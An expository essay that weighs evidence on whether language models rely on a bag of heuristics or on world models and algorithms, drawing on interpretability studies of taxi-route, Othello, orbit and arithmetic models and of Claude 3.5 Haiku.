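A model can also predict legal moves well without any representation of the game. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for stricter tests, which they tried on models trained on taxi routes.

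Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. The map has 4,580 intersections. The researchers trained separate models on shortest routes, shortest routes found after randomly changing the length of each street, and random walks. The compression test checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The distinction test checked whether it allowed different continuations after routes to different places. The researchers also forced the models to take detours.

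| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. All three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, so the usual measure hid large differences between them. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. The reconstructed map was much more accurate when they used routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate.

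*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* objects that such tests are sensitive to a threshold, the minimum probability at which researchers count a turn as one the model allows. Vafa and colleagues used 1% and also tried other thresholds.

A more serious objection comes from the random-walk model's activations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) identified 99.6% of intersections from these activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model made the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The model also seems to encode the streets. When they inserted an intersection and gave the model a direction, the feature for the correct next intersection grew the most for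 76.6% of streets.

The model first has to work out where it is, and then chooses a turn by adding two influences. The current intersection raises the logits of legal turns, and a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass, raises the logits of turns that lead there. Removing the compass left the turns legal, but the model could rarely reach distant destinations. Combining the two influences is similar to how Haiku combines the size of a sum with its last digit.

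Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their features overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination are rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the true position weakens and a wrong intersection can become more active, so the model makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. In the compression test, the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 whose continuations failed. The test therefore seems to measure how hard the continuation is, rather than whether the model recognises that two routes have reached the same place.

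If that diagnosis is right, giving the model its correct location should help. When the researchers added the correct intersection's feature after every move, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Both measures improved as predicted, but most of the failures remained, so losing track of its location may not be the model's only problem.

The reply is also much weaker for the other two models. By the same standard, their activations reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, although both had a working goal compass. These models were trained on efficient routes, which are closer to what real taxis drive. A sense of direction plus some local rules is still a plausible description of them, and they failed under detours, as we would expect if that description were right.

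### Passing the test with a bag of rules

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two Othello models. The one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while the one trained on synthetic games did well and played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced. The neurons with local rules come from a model of the second kind, trained on random legal moves. A model with enough local rules can evidently pass tests meant to detect a coherent picture of the game, so one that passes may still be using heuristics.

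In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The researchers concluded that models tend to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike, which makes sense because their training rewards only predicting legal moves.

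The taxi model does something similar, even though it also has an accurate map. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar features, so if the model confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. Grouping positions by their legal moves is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a more complete representation.

### Orbits without gravity

The main case in the 2025 paper is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

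$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, gives a model a small amount of new training and examines how it generalises. A model that already represents masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn a quantity that depends on them. When the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from many more systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers,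 on five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers describe the model as having piecemeal heuristics. Its poor predictions are good evidence that it doesn't readily apply Newton's law, but the five formulas are weak evidence that it uses five different rules. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so it could also produce a different strange law each time from predictions that were just inaccurate.

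Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the model received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. As with number tokens in a language model, the tokens for neighbouring intervals start out unrelated, and the model has to learn that the intervals are close. It learned this only roughly, since the best linear reading of position from its token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

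Liu and colleagues trained new models directly on the coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. What these models represented depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Reading of the force ($R^2$) | Reading of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A model given a long history of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, whereas a model given only two positions has to work out how the planet's motion is changing, which requires the force. The long-history models also predicted more accurately. A model can therefore lack Newton's law and still have a general method that works for every orbit, rather than a bag of heuristics.

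These results come only from probes, so the models may encode these quantities without using them. The new task was also simpler, with one planet and a fixed strength of gravity, so the models never had to account for different masses. The results show that a transformer can learn an orderly description of orbits, but not that the original model had one.

Each of these models was trained on a single kind of data. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit model a "foundation model", a term usually reserved for large models with many uses. The orbit model's failure is weak evidence of how a general language model would handle a physics problem.

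### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one such general model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have taken an intermediate step, identifying the state as Texas before recalling the capital, or it could have associated Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

The attribution graph for this prompt showed both a two-step path and a shortcut. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The shortcut led directly from Dallas to the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something other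 than a capital.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for an intermediate step than the suppression experiments, because the researchers changed only the state features and Haiku gave the new state's capital, even though the prompt still said Dallas. Other replacements worked too, but places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

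The steps in this path are clearly ordered, since Haiku has to represent Texas before it can use it to find Austin. The shortcut adds its own support for the same answer, so the final choice is still partly a sum. Haiku answered correctly, so we can't learn anything about its mistakes from this example. A model that relied mainly on shortcuts should do worse on small towns, which its training text rarely mentions together with the state capital, even when it can name the town's state. Comparing small towns with large cities would test how much each path matters.

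### Symptoms and diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate step when Haiku answered a medical question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

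The prompt never names pre-eclampsia, but Haiku had active features for it. Their strongest input came from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. So Haiku did use the diagnosis to reach its answer, although several symptoms contributed to that diagnosis with different weights.

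Given a second prompt, about a sudden severe headache, Haiku asked about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain supported this answer, which is medically sound. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis.

The least orderly case involved a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, for whom Haiku produced a question about chest pain. Features for heart failure favoured this answer and received input from the ankles and the breathlessness, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also favoured it but received only weak input from the symptoms listed. More general features for heart symptoms added support. The researchers could not tell whether Haiku was comparing the two diagnoses or just combining several reasons to mention chest pain. They say Haiku often seems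 to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

The evidence for this is weaker than for pre-eclampsia, because it comes from an attribution graph without a reported intervention. Asking about chest pain was also sensible, so Haiku did not fail in the way a bag of heuristics might. A better test would change the case so that chest pain no longer helps distinguish the two diagnoses, but keep the other symptoms that suggest heart trouble. If Haiku only adds up associations, it should still ask about chest pain.

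## Is the bag of heuristics a general account of how models think?

Haiku's overlapping reasons for asking about chest pain suggest that a bag of heuristics could describe much more than arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues wrote that their finding could apply to other reasoning tasks. They also argued that improving models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, not just adjustments to a trained model's activations. They suspected that models learn simple rules early in training and then keep reinforcing them.

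### World models and rules of thumb

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, contrasts bags of heuristics with world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes a world model as an internal representation that captures causes, compresses what it represents instead of listing statistical associations, and is easy to use for the task at hand. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, has these qualities, unlike Ptolemy's astronomy, which added circles to circles until the predictions were roughly right.

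Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that if the heuristics account of Othello-GPT is right, the network is more like Ptolemy's system than an orrery. Its representation of the board affects its moves, but its rules apply to particular squares and would not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board. This is hard to test directly because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. It would be fairer to test whether the network learns the larger game faster than an untrained one.

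Mitchell concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. She thinks people probably use heuristics too, but that our limited memory, speed and energy force us to find more general models. She thinks similar constraints might help machines. The modular-addition networks that generalised only under weight decay are a small example of such a constraint helping.

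Others have stated the claim more strongly. Christopher Mims's 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, suggested that endless rules of thumb could explain why models are so large, need so much data and might be levelling off in performance. Gary Marcus's *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* treats failures of reasoning as part of a deeper inability to form robust models of the world. One of his examples is an AI-generated video in which a chess player moves the opponent's pawn sideways, but a video generator's mistake is weak evidence of how a language model represents chess. Quanta Magazine took a milder view, reporting that researchers looking for a complete world model find disconnected pieces, but that a model can hold enough of them to be very useful.

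Much of the evidence for these broad claims comes from studies of short sums and of small networks trained on a single task. Testing the claims requires studying larger models and other tasks.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

A counting algorithm should work equally well whatever it counts. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested this on o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The models had to count the items in lists separated by vertical bars. Each list had 7 to 650 items, with no duplicates and all of one kind: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols.

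The researchers defined the semantic gap as a model's accuracy on the kind of item it handled best minus its accuracy on the kind it handled worst. They also tried naming the separator in the prompt and putting tags around every item. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Plain list | Separator named | Items in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
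| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The paper's headline figure of over 40 points therefore comes from o3 alone. Each model was tested on only 80 lists of each kind. Even if a model counted all six kinds equally well, the gap between its best and worst scores could average up to 14 points by chance, so the gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi could be noise. Claude's gap is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, and o3's is much larger.

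It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes these gaps. Chemical names averaged 41 tokens and cities about 3, so lists with the same number of items could differ greatly in length. When the researchers gave all lists the same number of tokens, every model had a gap above 25 points. But 1,000 tokens hold about 300 cities and only 24 chemicals, so the models had to count very different numbers of items. Comparing short chemical names with long city names would keep both the number of items and the number of tokens equal. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because models did surprisingly badly at counting symbols, the shortest items.

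Another experiment is evidence against the claim in the paper's title. The researchers shuffled the tokens within each item, which destroys most of its meaning. When the prompt also named the separator, the results were similar to those for ordinary lists. The researchers say this suggests that models respond to the distribution of tokens rather than their meaning.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models approximate algorithms without implementing them. The best support for this may be a side finding that more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with about a tenth if wrong answers were spread evenly. This suggests that the models often estimated instead of counting. With more reasoning effort, o3's accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to grow.

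The gaps also grew when the models could run Python, although their accuracy improved. A program counts any list correctly, so the models probably made the remaining errors by not using one or by copying the list into it incorrectly. Such errors would not show how the models themselves count.

### Several kinds of mechanism in one model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who also worked on the later study of taxi routes, reject the choice between rules of thumb and real understanding. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

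| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, active across languages and for images |
| State of the world | Facts about a situation, including changes | Othello-GPT's representation of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one general rule | The small network that does modular addition by adding angles |

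A model that reaches a higher tier on some tasks keeps its simpler mechanisms. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can have, so it ends up with what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel, from memorised passages to general circuits. They compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

They cite a study by Merullo and colleagues as systematic evidence. The team estimated how much small changes to different weights (the numbers a network learns in training) would worsen a model's predictions, on average across many inputs. Weights that matter for many inputs have a larger average effect than weights that store one memorised passage. Removing the weights with little average effect suppressed recitation and answers from memory but largely preserved logical reasoning. This is good evidence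 that models contain different kinds of mechanism, but a weight that matters for many inputs could be part of a widely useful heuristic as easily as part of an algorithm.

Worse mechanisms can also override a sound one. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The model had a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but it was still less likely to accept a valid syllogism if the premises were implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations". *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports a similar problem with balancing parentheses. Some neurons and attention heads reliably promote the correct token over the alternatives, but unreliable ones can outweigh them. This kind of analysis includes contributions to wrong answers, which Nikankin and colleagues left out of their account of arithmetic errors.

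Beckmann and Queloz reply to critics such as Mitchell by separating crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which lets it find a new rule on the spot. They accept that models have been weak at fluid understanding, but argue that this doesn't rule out crystallised understanding. However, their best example of principled understanding is a one-layer network trained only on modular addition, and they describe large models as using a "bag of tricks" for addition.

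*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that ordinary language models use general methods. It tested 12 language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state determines what an observer sees. No single known method matched the language models' predictions across all 75 versions of the task. The study concludes that language models use different algorithms under different conditions, with separate stages in different layers. On this account, they use a mixture of methods, but each is more general than a rule about particular inputs.

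### What would count against a bag of heuristics

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "bag of heuristics" loosely. Every neuron in a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the final logits always combine many partial contributions. Every neuron also fires on some set of inputs, which a researcher could describe as a rule. Both facts are true even of the small network that adds angles. If they were enough to make a model a bag of heuristics, no experiment on a transformer could count against the idea.

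A computer chip running column addition poses the same problem. Each transistor responds to a local condition, and a list of those conditions would not look like carrying. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an account of computation that allows both descriptions to be true. Roughly, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the system, and changing those parts has the effects that changing the variables would have in the algorithm. Researchers may therefore see heuristics in single neurons that together carry out an algorithm.

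The bag-of-heuristics account is testable only if it means more than that contributions are added together. The original account went further, describing separate rules in no particular order. That description suggests four tests.

| Test | Expected from an algorithm | Expected from a bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Later steps need the results of earlier ones | Rules work directly from the input |
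| Shared intermediate value | Swapping it changes all dependent answers as predicted | No single swap does this |
| Inputs beyond the training range | Accuracy holds up or declines gradually | Accuracy collapses where the rules run out |
| Irrelevant details | They make no difference | They change which answers are right |

The order of steps is weak evidence by itself, because some of the heuristics in Llama 3 also pass information to later neurons. Checking whether irrelevant details change the answer is a better test, but a model with a sound procedure can still fail it if it reads its input unreliably. That is one reason the counting study doesn't settle the question.

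Swapping an intermediate value is a more direct test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed this because a probe can find information that a network never uses. If a model computes (4+5)×3 by first finding 9, replacing the 9 with the 7 from another problem should change its answer from 27 to 21. The same swap should work in any calculation that uses the sum.

The weakness is that researchers have to search for the value, and a powerful enough search will always find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the search can use arbitrarily complex functions. The activations usually retain enough information to recover the whole input, so the function can carry out the algorithm itself. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights passed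 the swap test perfectly when the task was to complete a sentence with the correct name.

Restricting the search to linear functions avoids this problem, but it assumes that models store information linearly. A successful swap is more convincing if the function is simple and the swap also works on inputs the researchers didn't use to find the function. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler functions were enough as training progressed, so the complexity required could indicate how clearly a network implements an algorithm.

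Tests beyond the training range have a different limit. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that no finite set of correct answers can prove that a model has learned a rule. In their example, taken from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68+57, for example, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

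The same argument applies to people, so it can't show that models in particular lack rules. The researchers' contrast between a gradual decline and a sudden collapse is more useful. Their models added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in training, then failed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but did not remove the collapse. This evidence isn't decisive, since Shintani's networks failed partly because digits appeared in unfamiliar positions, which can happen even to a model with a sound rule for each column. Outsiders also usually don't know the training range of commercial models.

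Researchers should give up the view that a model uses a bag of heuristics for a task if a simple swap of an internal value works on new inputs across the whole range, and the supposed rules affect the answer only through that value. If thorough searches find no such value and accuracy depends on which local patterns are present, they should instead give up the view that the model uses an algorithm.

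Llama 3.1's handling of questions about months nearly meets the first standard, because copying the sum from an ordinary addition problem into a month question usually produced the matching month. Similar tests of carrying in Olmo mostly failed. Nikankin and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the neurons behind the original claim.

### From one forward pass to a whole system

Even if every forward pass were a bag of heuristics, the whole system could still reason. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has only a finite table of rules such as "in this state, if you read a 1, write a 0 and move left". It can run any algorithm because it applies the table repeatedly and records its results on a tape. A model that reasons in writing also runs the same network repeatedly and records its results as text. Barman and colleagues point out that although transformers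 can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this does not show that training teaches them to.

Heuristics make more mistakes than a Turing machine's rules, so a system built on them needs some way to catch errors. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-step argument has every step right only 0.7% of the time. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets up to three independent attempts at each one, that rises to 99.95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and most tasks have no perfect checker, but the accuracy of one forward pass can still be a poor guide to what a system can do.

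In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, came in November. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, that December, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard problems, also declared the benchmark's Tier 4 saturated. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%.

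The benchmark result alone would be weaker evidence. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a saturated benchmark is not reliable evidence of the ability it was designed to test, partly because developers compete for high scores. But a correct proof of an open problem is new mathematics regardless of how the system found it.

These results refute the claim that AI systems built on language models cannot carry out long, original reasoning. They also refute Mims's 2025 suggestion that performance might be levelling off, at least for mathematics. Even if forward passes consist of heuristics, a system can evidently still prove deep theorems.

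The proofs do not show what happens inside a forward pass, since a system could use heuristics to generate many possible steps and keep the ones that survive checking. Nikankin and colleagues' account of how Llama 3 8B handles small sums is therefore no more or less likely than before. Their suggestion that better mathematics may need changes to training also remains plausible, because developers have changed how they train models. The proofs alone do not show how much of the improvement came from better forward passes and how much from longer reasoning, tools and checking. They are also weaker evidence about tasks such as medical diagnosis, where no program can verify each step.

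### Have the diagnoses predicted or fixed anything?

A diagnosis is more useful if it predicts new mistakes or leads to a repair. Sasaki and colleagues fitted formulas that predicted a model's preferences on held-out comparisons of quantities with units, including the close ones where it made most of its errors. The formula with every candidate heuristic explained 89% of the variation over all pairs of metric lengths. For close pairs it explained 69%, less than the 76% explained by the two signs alone. The held-out comparisons were of the same kind as those used for fitting, so this doesn't show that the account would predict errors on a different task.

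In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit addition to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. The predictions were more than 90% accurate, and the same probes worked well on written solutions to word problems that involved only addition. When the researchers asked the model to redo only the steps that the probes flagged, its accuracy improved and few correct steps changed. The repair worked on a new kind of input, but it doesn't depend on whether the model adds with heuristics or an algorithm, because the probes only need to detect signs of an error.

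Other repairs have been harder to use. Naganna and colleagues corrected most arithmetic errors by copying in activations from a run where the model had solved the same problem in another format. Activations from word problems corrected about 90% of division errors. But the user would already have the answer from the first run. Their results suggest that writing the calculation as code would be a simpler fix. Wen and colleagues needed no second run to correct carries, but they raised the share of fully correct sums by only about four percentage points. Transluce's repair of the 9.11 error had a larger effect, but nobody has shown that it works when the longer decimal is the larger one.

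Outside arithmetic too, errors can be hard to fix even when a model's internal information is accurate. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four interventions on models asked to recognise medical hazards. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases in a Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model caught only 65 of 144 hazards. One steering method, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. This raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 (45% to 56%).

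Basu describes a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The figure seems to come from subtracting the 45% detection rate from the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks cases and doesn't depend on a cutoff. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss most hazards if its cutoff for flagging them were very high. Training might correct such a cutoff better than steering does, since training closed most of a similar gap in Yuchi and colleagues' number comparisons.
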